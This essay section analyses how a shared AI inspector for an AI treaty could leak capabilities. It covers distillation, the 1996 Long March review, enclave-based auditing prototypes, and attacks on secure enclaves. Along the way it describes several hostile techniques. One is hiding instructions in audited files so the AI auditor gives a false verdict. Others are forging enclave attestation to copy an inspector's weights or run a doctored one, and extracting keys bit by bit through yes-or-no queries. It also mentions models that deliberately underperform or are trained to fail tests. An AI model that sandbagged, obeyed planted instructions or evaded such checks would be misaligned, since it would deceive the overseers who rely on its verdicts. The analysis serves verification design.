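A shared inspector would add little to routine diagnosis. On Sagtani and Garg's test faults, the mid-range model GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.68 without special training. A lagging party can find many ordinary mistakes with a model like that, so it would gain most from an inspector that found what its own engineers and models had missed. Still, 1,200 worked diagnoses were enough to train a weak model to diagnose artificial faults fairly well. A lagging party that collected detailed reports over several years could use them for training as well as for repairs.

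The inspector could limit this help by naming the broken rule and the evidence, without explaining the cause or suggesting a repair. That works for a clear violation, but with the idle chips, the cause is the party's defence. The inspector could tell the leading party only that the gap had an innocent explanation, but the lagging party would still learn from this that it was wasting capacity.

### A million answers, a million verdicts and 40 questions

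These gains can be roughly estimated, although nobody has run such a comparison with an inspector. If the lagging party collected a million written answers of 2,000 tokens each, it would have two billion tokens. This answer length is an assumption, but it fits the US agencies' description of billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model's initial training used about three bits of its capacity per token. At that rate, the student model could learn up to six billion bits from the answers. The true figure would be lower, because the student could already predict much of the text.

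A million answers could plausibly teach a narrow skill well. They would bring Thinking Machines Lab's small model to about 66% on the maths problems, on the trend the lab measured. But they would be a small part of the material for a complete modern assistant. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model for working with software tools whose training on example answers used over 290 billion tokens. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to two billion tokens, less than 1% of that. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were the same length, they would come to about 300 billion tokens, enough for that whole stage of training.

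A million true-or-false verdicts carry at most a million bits, or about 470,000 if the inspector approves one attempt in ten. The written answers could therefore contain several thousand times as much information. Even if only a tenth of their content were new to the student, the ratio would still be in the hundreds. A million verdicts are still enough for serious reinforcement learning. That is 130 times as many as Sagtani and Garg used. The main training runs in *Soft-SVeRL* had 500 steps with a batch of 256, or 128,000 graded attempts if the batch counts single attempts. The student would probably become more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do but learn few methods it had never tried, since training on verdicts only selects among its own attempts.

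If the inspector gave only true-or-false verdicts, an audit of 40 questions would provide at most 40 bits, too few to be useful for training. Even 40 written answers would be only a thirtieth of the number that Sagtani and Garg used to teach one narrow task. Collecting the 400,000 answers that Thinking Machines Lab used would take 10,000 such audits.

Diagnosis is different because a single answer can be valuable. Sagtani and Garg built their cases from 30 types of problem, and five yes-or-no questions can distinguish 32 possibilities. If the lagging party could choose the questions and each run had only one problem, 40 correct verdicts could identify the type of problem in each of eight broken training runs. In an audit of the lagging party, however, the leading party chooses the questions and has no reason to ask about faults unrelated to compliance. The risk is greater if the lagging party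 may request practice audits to check its compliance in advance.

A query budget that covered only formal audits would also miss the trial period. Visiting experts with fast equipment might produce a million answers in a few weeks, and Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges in a day. The experts could take home their judgment of the inspector but would have to leave the saved answers at the site.

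### What the inspector adds to public models

Answers from an inspector at the common level would teach the lagging party nothing new. The common level here includes models that the lagging party can question but not download. If Chinese companies can already get millions of answers from American public models, a few dozen more from an equally capable inspector would make no difference. American companies are trying to close off this access. If they succeed, the same inspector would become more valuable to a Chinese party without becoming more capable.

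Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which it does not offer to the general public. If an inspector were based on a similarly restricted model, the audits and trials might be the lagging party's only chance to question that model.

Even then, some skills would transfer better than others. Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which student models picked up a stronger model's style and confidence but not its accuracy. Students can also go wrong on long tasks because they learn from situations the stronger model gets into. After an early mistake that the stronger model would never have made, they have no example to follow. This suggests that long, independent work is harder to copy than short answers. Anthropic is more worried because it found that general reasoning transfers and that the gains spread to other subjects. A distilled model can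 help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either.

Kimi K3 is the hardest case to interpret. At its release it ranked above Claude Fable 5 on a leading coding leaderboard, although the US agencies say Moonshot had trained it on Fable 5's answers. The head of Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, told The Information that the model challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot credits new design features and better training methods and data, which it says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before. Distillation could also have contributed, but a model that only imitated Fable 5 would be unlikely to overtake it. A lagging party can probably do more with an inspector's answers if it has strong researchers of its own.

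The benefit would also shrink as public models caught up with the inspector. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that distillers care most about the newest abilities.

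## Know-how that passes through findings, test sets and joint work

A lagging party could also learn from an inspection without collecting answers in bulk, perhaps from one finding, one well-designed test or a few months of work beside the rival's engineers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks to a state that does AI safety research with a rival. The research might advance the world's most capable AI systems, which a state would regret if it had hoped to benefit alone. It might help the rival in particular, and so narrow the leader's lead. It might expose secrets about other technology, since a study of how AI could attack a country's computer networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. And it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a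 system that both sides use.

Capability transfer mainly means helping the rival. A new frontier technique developed through joint work can also be a transfer, if the leading party would otherwise have found it first and kept it to itself.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could more easily work together on researching verification methods and writing common protocols than on building infrastructure or developing evaluations. They do not advise against joint work in any of these four areas.

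### Confirming a claim or discovering something

Their favourable view of verification depends on a distinction between attesting, which means confirming a claim somebody has already made about a system, and uncovering, which means finding out something new about it. A checker is attesting when given a model and a dataset to confirm or refute the developer's claim to have trained the model on that dataset. A checker who receives only the model and works out what data went into it is uncovering.

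Attestation methods increase confidence in a claim but usually don't improve a model. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, a way to prove how much computing power went into a training run would probably not help anyone build a better model. Evaluations, by contrast, are meant to uncover what a model can do, and some of the techniques that reveal an ability also improve it. Verification can also reveal more than whether a claim is true. Mathematical methods for proving that a system meets its specification sometimes turn up properties that its developers did not know about, and inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may notice how the owner protects them.

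A shared AI inspector would both verify compliance and uncover new information. The main reason to prefer an AI to fixed software is that it could follow up a strange result with a new test, which is uncovering. The favourable judgment on verification therefore doesn't extend to an inspector that investigates. That judgment also concerns research on methods, which two sides can do without giving each other access to any real system.

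The parties could try to limit the inspector to attesting by requiring the inspected party to declare everything first. Nuclear arms control often worked this way. Under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union reported the number, type and location of their weapons, and inspectors checked the reports mostly by simple measurement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. However, an earlier system focused on the nuclear facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. An AI inspector that only confirmed declared training runs would likewise miss undeclared ones.

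### What one audit can teach

Learning that something can be done is sometimes valuable in itself. Suppose a lagging party has 32 untested research ideas, each of which would take ten months to try and has a one in five chance of working. It should expect to spend about 50 months before one succeeds. If it learns which idea has already worked for its rival, and can repeat the success nine times in ten, the expected time falls to about 11 months. In this invented example, five bits of information, enough to name one idea out of 32, save the lagging party about 39 months.

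A compliance verdict can convey this kind of information by itself. Suppose the agreement caps the computing power that may go into one model, and the inspector confirms that the leading party's new model stayed under the cap. The lagging party can try the public version of the model, so it learns that those abilities can be achieved under the cap. If its engineers had assumed that they would need ten times as much computing power, they now have a good reason to stop asking for more chips and look for a better method. Developers already advertise how efficiently they train their models, and a verdict would make such claims believable. The parties cannot prevent this by restricting the inspector's output, because the verdict itself conveys the information. They could set a looser cap to reveal less about efficiency, but it would also restrain them less.

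A rival can also learn from how the inspector works. Evaluators use elicitation, which means techniques that draw out abilities ordinary use of a model would miss. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. An instruction this short is easy to copy and needs no new training.

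The lagging party would see these techniques best when the inspector audited that party's own models. The inspector would enter its prompts into a model that the lagging party had built, possibly running on that party's computers, and the party's engineers could save every prompt unless an enclave hid them. They might use the best ones in their products within days. The same would be true of any tools the inspector gave the model, or any brief retraining that improved its performance.

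A developer who has the test problems and the scoring method can also train a model on them. Bucknall and colleagues are also concerned that, even if nobody trains on the tasks, a numerical test lets a developer who wants the ability tell whether its latest attempt is better than the one before. Difficult tests also attract effort simply because people want a higher score, though this may be welcome when the test measures safety.

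Leaked tasks also spoil the audit. A model trained on the test questions will score above its real ability, or its developer may train it to fail them. The parties could retire each task after one use, but a retired task still shows what the next one may look like. For example, a rival that worked out the 30 types of problem behind Sagtani and Garg's cases could produce as many new cases as it liked.

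Some parts of evaluation are much less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing the general software that runs tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, or in working together on tests for false and biased content. Two rivals could therefore agree on the software and each write their own tests for dangerous abilities. The lagging party's tests would probably be weaker, because it would lack the leader's elicitation techniques.

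### A rumour and a proof

An episode from September 2026 shows how quickly a well-equipped rival can act on a little information. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions can break down is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On the night of September 7, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, a result widely regarded by mathematicians as a step towards the Navier–Stokes problem. The next day, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down, because the equations sometimes give a fluid infinite speed.

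Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress during the previous week and had used their method on the full problem. OpenAI denied using their work. However, in its own account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the company said it began the effort on September 1 "after hearing a rumor" that it later connected with the two mathematicians. Its agents had the answer on September 5, about 88 hours after the first one started.

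Other factors could explain the speed. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which produced roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI also may not have needed the pair's drafts to find the approach, which goes back to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's model had also solved the Euler problem, by entirely different means.

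One possible route is through drafts entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which Buckmaster says may be relevant. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data but does not rule out that anonymised usage data improved its models.

Rivals with similar systems and the same list of famous problems will also sometimes solve the same one at nearly the same time. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of computing with algebraic formulas, and OpenAI released its own later that day. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic showed that any circuit for the problem must have a size of at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where n is the size of the problem, while OpenAI proved a weaker lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Anthropic's announcement may have hurried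 OpenAI's, but the different bound suggests that OpenAI had its own argument.

The Navier–Stokes case is an imperfect example of a rival reproducing a result, because OpenAI solved a larger problem than the pair had. But OpenAI says a rumour was enough to start its effort. The case also shows how hard it is to measure a transfer afterwards. If a lagging party announced a breakthrough a month after auditing its rival, the rival would suspect that the audit had helped, and the lagging party might be unable to prove that it hadn't.

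### Skill that passes between people

Much of what engineers know never gets into a document. People pass on this tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which odd results deserve a second look, by working together. For example, an experienced evaluator may suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose because its mistakes are too regular. The evaluator could write this down as a rule, but a newcomer would still need to see many cases to know what "too regular" means.

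Building an inspector jointly would spread this kind of skill because the two teams would have to solve problems together. When a trial audit gave a wrong verdict, the engineers would look for the cause side by side, and the less experienced team would see what the other checked first and what it ignored. The leading party could forbid its staff to hand over documents, but it would be hard to stop the other team from learning by watching them work.

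Business joint ventures offer a precedent. American technology firms set them up in China to reach its market and its engineers, and Bucknall and colleagues write that these ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. In AI, they point to the research institute that Microsoft opened in China in 1998, whose first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Both sides benefited, since a team at the institute introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced deep learning everywhere.

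American and Chinese researchers publish together more than researchers from any other two countries, so a joint project would add little to the general skills they already share. But it could transfer the leading companies' unpublished know-how, and the engineers who have that know-how are also the ones most useful to the project.

The two sides could limit this by each building certain parts alone, to an agreed specification, and delivering them finished. But a team that receives a finished part has more reason to fear a backdoor than one that watched it being built. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing everything in public, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. That would reduce the fear of a backdoor, but it would also make whatever the leading party contributed available to everyone, including its rival.

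Simple devices avoid most of these difficulties. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues draw on a 2024 study of such transfers by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to give two reasons why this worked. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

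This fits the account of tacit knowledge. Soviet engineers could already build advanced weapons, so they presumably needed only a basic design, which they could adapt without Americans working beside them. A lock that depended closely on the workings of a particular warhead would have been much harder to explain safely.

Parts of an AI inspection system resemble the early locks. Two rivals could exchange the design of an optical splitter, or the rules for recording hashes of network traffic, and each could build its own version. But nobody can explain in a few diagrams how to train the inspector itself, a model that notices deception, and the people who know how would reveal a good deal about their other models by teaching it.

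### The Long March reviews

American satellite companies' review of a Chinese rocket failure is a closer parallel to an AI audit. On February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B rocket crashed just after lift-off, destroying an American satellite. China's state launch company blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the unit that measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers would not cover further launches without an independent review, so the Chinese company invited Loral, whose subsidiary had built the satellite, to lead one. Two engineers from Hughes (another American satellite maker), one from Daimler-Benz Aerospace and several retired experts also took part.

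The committee, made up of outsiders, had to say whether it believed the explanation China had put forward. Its members met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing. They interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and no US official monitored the meetings, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in 2003.

The committee was not satisfied, because the explanation did not account for all the flight data. In its preliminary report, the committee noted that the fault could lie in two other places and recommended testing all three possibilities. One of the two was the unit's follow-up frame, which the Chinese engineers had considered and rejected. The committee's secretary faxed the report to China on May 10, before any US official had reviewed it. Around May 20, the Chinese began testing the follow-up frame. They finished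 about a month later, and in September they announced that the fault had been in the frame.

US government records show that China received meeting minutes, technical questions, alternative explanations, proposed tests, and advice on quality control and backup systems, but not that it received the design of a missile or a guidance system. In 1996 the Defense Department judged it very likely that the committee had led China to the true fault. A team from several US agencies that reviewed the case again in 1998 was more concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure and could apply the same approach to any rocket or missile.

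Loral's manager for technology controls had briefed the committee on what it could do without an export licence. Members could ask questions, request clarification, accept or reject China's conclusions, and discuss anything already public. The advice about public information was wrong. In the State Department's view, an expert can provide a controlled service while using only public information, because experts convey expertise when they choose what to mention and use it to steer the discussion. The same reasoning applies to an AI inspector built on a public model. The lagging party may already have the model, but it can still learn where to look from the inspector's remark about a particular program.

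Years later, in January 2002, Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement without admitting or denying the charges. It paid $14 million to the government and had to spend the rest on its own export controls. According to the U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002), the company was charged with violating the Arms Export Control Act by turning over technology that helped China improve its missile guidance. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million and acknowledged that the offences were serious. In a briefing that January, the State Department (2003) said the companies had acted despite repeated warnings.

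Some of those charges concerned an earlier failure, in January 1995. Hughes had worked closely with Chinese engineers to investigate it, and a Commerce Department official had cleared the resulting report without consulting the Defense Department. Defense officials later concluded that Hughes had shown China serious flaws in the Chinese method of modelling the forces on a rocket in flight. The correction to this method would apply to later rockets as well.

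Even confirmation can count as help. In 2000, Lockheed Martin agreed to a $13 million settlement over its assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. The State Department's charges included both identifying flaws in Chinese testing procedures and confirming the results of Chinese tests that had found faulty insulation. An engineer who suspects a fault and hears an expert agree can stop looking elsewhere. This weakens the idea that attesting to a claim is safe, because the person who makes the claim is not always sure of it.

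Loral disputed most of this account. It maintained that China alone had identified the fault as a defective solder joint, that the committee had agreed without doing any tests, and that no significant technology had passed to China. It later denied that any of China's improvements to the rocket came from its part in the review. The timing of the Chinese tests makes it hard to believe that the review had no effect. But nobody knows how much longer the Chinese would have taken alone, and they already had the flight data that did not fit their first explanation.

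The military value of the help is even less certain. The CIA saw no proliferation concern in the committee's report, while at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any transfers connected with satellite launches had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". The CIA compared satellite rockets with long-range missiles and found the same technology in six of 11 categories and similar technology in four. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists stressed the differences, for example that satellite rockets are longer and so bend more in flight. China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 through 2002, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but its own engineers may deserve most of the credit.

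### What an automated inspector would keep to itself

A purely automated inspector would have avoided part of what happened in 1996. It would have held no meetings in Beijing, so Chinese engineers could not have watched experienced colleagues reason through a failure. If its operators wiped its memory, it would also retain nothing from the data centres it inspected. Most tacit knowledge would therefore not be transferred during the audits themselves.

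Even with automated audits, people from the two sides would still meet. If their engineers built the inspector together, they would already have spent months with each other. They would meet again whenever a party disputed a verdict, because somebody would have to explain why the inspector had reached it. The two sides could avoid joint construction if one built the inspector alone or each adapted a public model separately, but they would still have to meet over disputes.

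Automating the inspection does not stop the transfer of lessons that fit into a short message. The lagging party would learn as much about what is possible from a machine's verdict that a model stayed under the cap as from a human inspector's. Elicitation prompts and test tasks would also reach the inspected party unless the audit hid them. An AI that reviewed the rocket failure and reported in full could have named the follow-up frame, as the committee did.

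The inspector's requests need the same care as its verdicts. Loral's briefing in 1996 permitted questions, but a good question can show an engineer which explanation an expert doubts. An AI inspector that asked for the temperature log of one group of chips would reveal its suspicion to the people who fetched the log. The parties could prevent this by having the inspected party hand over a fixed, broad set of records at the start and barring the inspector from asking for more. The inspector could still follow up a suspicion within those records, but if the evidence lay outside them, it would have to report that it was unsure.

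## Enclaves, yes-or-no answers and query budgets

The main technical answer to these leaks is to run the inspector in a secure enclave, have its operators erase its memory after each audit, and let only a few bits leave the enclave. Researchers have built small working versions for science and business, but nobody has built one for a treaty.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google set out the general idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). They start from an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Instead of a cryptographic protocol, the two could use a language model, after agreeing on the model, the prompt, the input (one number each) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Cryptography already handles this case well, but a model could also answer questions that nobody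 can turn into a formula. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The model reads the company's code and databases, and may answer only YES or NO.

For this to work, the model must retain nothing between uses, both sides must be able to check every path by which information enters or leaves, and the model must be competent and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which an open model is a physical chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase it.

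In January 2025 the researchers thought the available models too weak for the role. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when asked whether colourings of a network obeyed a simple rule. Models did better at writing a program to do the check. Models have improved greatly since, but having them write a program would still suit an inspector, because both sides can read a short program before it runs.

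The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a similar design in which a model in an enclave reads a company's private program and releases only a score for the program's weaknesses.

### Rowstron's audit step by step

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes the most complete prototype for this kind of audit. The prototype uses three AI agents. The Verifier works for the verifying party and asks the questions. The Prover works for the inspected party and holds its files. The Auditor, which corresponds to the shared inspector, runs in an enclave between them.

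The Prover first signs a ticket that limits the audit, for example to 40 questions with up to 50 file requests each. The Auditor then starts, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the program that is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider checks such a statement. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the program's hash must match the approved one, and the statement must contain a random number that the outsider has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

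Before the questions start, the Prover hashes every file and gives the Auditor the list. If a file changes during the audit, its hash no longer matches and the audit stops.

The Verifier breaks a broad requirement into narrow questions and chooses each one in light of the previous answer. To answer, the Auditor can list, search and read the Prover's files. Each request q and reply a goes into a chained record, in which every new hash also covers the one before:

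H_i = hash(H_{i−1}, q_i, a_i)

Both agents sign the chain as it grows, so neither party can later alter an entry without changing every hash that follows.

The Auditor may answer only true, false, unsure or error, and a fixed filter blocks anything else. The Verifier receives a signed certificate for each answer but no explanation. At the end of the audit, the Auditor writes a full log of the questions, its reasoning and its findings, encrypted so that only the Prover can read it. The Auditor keeps no memory from one audit to the next.

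### Why 40 questions leak at most 80 bits

Suppose the Verifier asks n questions and each has k possible answers. There are at most kⁿ different sequences of answers. The Verifier ends the audit with one of them, so it can distinguish at most kⁿ possibilities about the files. In bits, that is

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k

With four possible answers, each question yields at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and 40 questions yield at most 80 bits. Clever questions do not raise this limit, since each answer is still one of four. If the parties dropped "error" as an answer, the limit would fall to about 63 bits.

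Eighty bits are far too few to copy a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, has eight trillion bits of weights, so copying them this way would take 100 billion audits. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long. A hostile Verifier could ask whether the key's first bit is 1, then its second, and so on, and have the whole key after 256 questions, or seven audits. The inspected party therefore needs a limit across all audits as well as within each one, or it must change its keys between audits.

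The calculation also assumes that the Verifier learns only the answers. If it could distinguish 16 delays before each answer, the delay could carry another four bits, and 40 questions could leak 240 bits instead of 80. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which seems acceptable for a treaty.

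### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with published code, treating the code as if it were private. The Verifier had the paper and five broad questions. Two of these asked whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. Of the 42 answers to these two questions, 37 were "yes". The other five looked correct when Rowstron checked them by hand. For example, one project's source files were empty skeletons.

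As a control, he repeated the audits with the wrong paper, chosen at random from the other 20, and all 42 answers were "no". With the right papers, the audits took about 20 to 85 minutes, and the system spent nearly all of that time waiting for the language model.

The remaining three questions were about the code alone: whether it seemed complete and tested, whether its quality was production or prototype, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should have made little difference to these answers, yet 18 of the 63 changed, mostly in what Rowstron considers borderline cases. Treaties also produce borderline cases, and a state is unlikely to accept an accusation if the inspector might have cleared it given different background documents.

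Erasing the system's memory between questions led it to contradict itself on the project with the empty files. It correctly reported that the code did not implement the paper, but then answered that the code seemed complete. A coding tool that had all the questions and full access to the files detected the contradiction.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about rival states. Rowstron emulated the enclave because the test computer's processor did not have one. He also used an outside frontier model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because he judged the smaller models that could run in an enclave to be weaker. The Auditor therefore sent Google the files that were supposed to stay private. That might be acceptable for a company with a confidentiality agreement, but hardly for a Chinese developer's training code.

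The test files also contained no attempts to deceive the Auditor. A dishonest party could hide instructions in its files that make the Auditor give a false verdict, and Rowstron does not claim to prevent this. He argues that the chained record preserves signed evidence of the attempt, and that the Verifier can ask the Auditor to look for such tricks. A court could order a company to open its files and show the evidence, but it could not easily force a major power to do so.

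### Letting the inspector write sentences

Restricting the inspector to four words is safe but makes it hard to explain a finding. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, measured what happens when a model in an enclave may write free text. Unlike Rowstron, they ran their three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, in a real enclave built from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip.

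The models answered questions about private documents, compared several parties' private collections and searched a private database. Duddu and He marked names, places, dates and similar details as secrets that the answers must not contain, then generated adversarial questions to extract them. Without defences, between 49% and 100% of the answers contained a secret verbatim, depending on the model and the task. The enclave kept outsiders from reading the computer's memory, but it did not keep the secrets out of the model's output.

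They added two defences. One was a kind of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity in the ways most likely to cause a leak and trains it not to leak despite the disturbance. The other was a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that seemed to reveal a secret. Together, the defences cut word-for-word leakage to between 0% and 4%. Scores on two general tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points, and one model became noticeably worse at comparing private collections, one of its intended tasks.

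A 4% leak rate would still be too high for an audit between rivals. If leaks were independent, a hostile questioner would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one leak in 40 attempts (1 − 0.96⁴⁰). The true rate may also be higher, because Duddu and He counted only secrets that an automatic tool had identified. Such a tool can find names and dates fairly easily, but a training method is harder to mark in advance, and a model could describe it without using any of the original words. Rowstron's fixed answers are safer for the most sensitive material.

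The running times were modest. A model took about two to three seconds to answer a question about a document. The check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite, when needed, another 29.4. Purely cryptographic methods keep the data encrypted throughout the computation, so nobody has to trust a chip. But Duddu and He cite one such system that needs about five minutes per token for a model of similar size, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours.

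Model size is also becoming less of an obstacle. The H100 that Duddu and He used does not encrypt its main memory or the links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but Nvidia's next generation encrypts both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters on the newer chips. They found that protection slowed it by only about 1% to 3% when the software was configured well, and by 30% to 40% when it was configured poorly. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business and did not test whether the protection was secure. Still, the slowdown no longer seems a good reason to choose a small model for the enclave.

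### What the 80-bit limit does not cover

The limit applies to the number of bits, regardless of how useful each bit is. A single bit can confirm that a training method works and save a rival months of trial and error. Rowstron suggests that the Prover could approve each question before the Auditor answers it, and Shumailov and colleagues would have both sides fix the prompt in advance. But a party that knows the questions can prepare for them. The parties could instead agree on several hundred permitted questions and draw 40 at random for each audit. Each side could veto questions that were too revealing without knowing which ones it would face.

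The limit also covers only what the verifying party learns. In Rowstron's design the inspected party learns much more, because its own agent supplies the files and records every request. Each of the 21 audits involved between 204 and 1,046 requests. The inspected party also receives the log with the Auditor's reasoning. If the lagging party were inspected, each audit would therefore give it a diagnosis of its own systems and a worked example of how a strong model investigates code. Written answers like these are far more useful for training a model than verdicts are.

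Two design changes could prevent most of this. The inspected party could load all its files into the enclave at the start, so that it never saw which ones the inspector read. The log could remain encrypted under a key split between the two sides, who would open it only in a dispute. But the accused party would then need its rival's consent to read the case against it.

A small query budget also restricts the audit. Seven of Rowstron's 21 audits needed more than 40 questions, and the longest used 54, which could leak up to 108 bits. Mistakes also matter more when nobody sees the reasons for a verdict. If each verdict had a 2% chance of being wrong, an audit of 40 questions would contain at least one error about 55% of the time. The verifying party could repeat a question if the answer looked suspicious, but this would use more of the budget, and the inspector might make the same mistake again.

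The parties could use fewer questions by asking broader ones. "Did this data centre train any undeclared model?" needs only one answer. But in Rowstron's system, the Verifier did much of the thinking outside the enclave by breaking broad questions into narrow ones. Given a single broad question, the inspector would have to plan the whole investigation alone, so it would need to be more capable, and its weights would be more valuable to a thief. A tighter limit on the inspector's output could therefore increase the risk from theft.

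No query budget protects the weights themselves. Shumailov and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they think using enclaves restricts the parties, in practice, to open models. Each side has to know what is running before it trusts the result. If the leading party supplied a secret model instead, the lagging party would still want to examine it for backdoors.

### Attacks on the enclave

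An enclave must keep its secrets from the machine's owner, who in an audit may be a rival state. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one of the main enclave technologies, explains that users must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever physically holds the computer. Several recent attacks show how much an enclave's security depends on that trust.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to servers with fully up-to-date protection. They extracted keys that the machines use to prove which program is running. Anyone with such a key can present an ordinary computer as a protected one. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected AI chips while running programs with no protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest enclaves from all three chipmakers.

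AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update could change the memory encryption in its current processors.

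*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different attack, using parts that cost $159. On Intel machines, it can forge the proof of which program is running. The attacker needs only one brief visit to the server. A government could do this in its own data centre, and the researchers note that it could compel other data centres to allow the visit.

Forged proofs would be especially damaging in an audit. The supplier of the inspector would normally send the weights encrypted and release the key only after the receiving machine proved it was a genuine enclave. With a forged proof, the lagging party could have the key sent to a computer it fully controlled and copy the weights. An inspected party could also run a doctored inspector that always reported it as compliant.

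Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD enclaves that lets whoever controls the host software read and change protected memory or forge the proof. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another that extracts the root secret behind these proofs from an older generation of AMD processors.

Side channels, which are indirect signals such as a program's timing, power use and memory access pattern, can also reveal what the program is doing. Duddu and He made every answer take the same amount of computation to hide its length, but left other side channels out of their study. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) found no systematic research on several side channels specific to language models in enclaves. So nobody can yet say how many bits an inspector would leak through side channels, and the 80-bit limit does not include them.

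*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that physical attacks on enclaves are harder in closely guarded data centres, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. Since the discovery of TEE.fail, some operators have begun to accept only processors known to be in secure places. Two states could similarly list the individual processors at a site they both guard.

They would also have to make sure they were connected to those processors. The usual proof identifies the software but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this.

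In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models and that companies and public institutes could already use them at scale. He would not rely on them if the United States or China were seriously trying to break in. For state secrets, he prefers a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Scher and Thiergart consider secure testing nearly solved in theory, at least for basic evaluations, but have similar doubts about the hardware.

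The table below gives a judgment of how much each measure would reduce each kind of transfer. "Closed" means the measure would stop the transfer if it worked as designed, "narrowed" means some transfer would remain, and "left open" means the measure would make little difference.

| Route of transfer | Secure enclave | Erasing memory after each audit | Fixed verdicts with a query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
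| Stealing the inspector's weights from the hardware | Narrowed | Left open | Left open |
| Stealing the leading party's files from the hardware | Narrowed | Narrowed | Left open |
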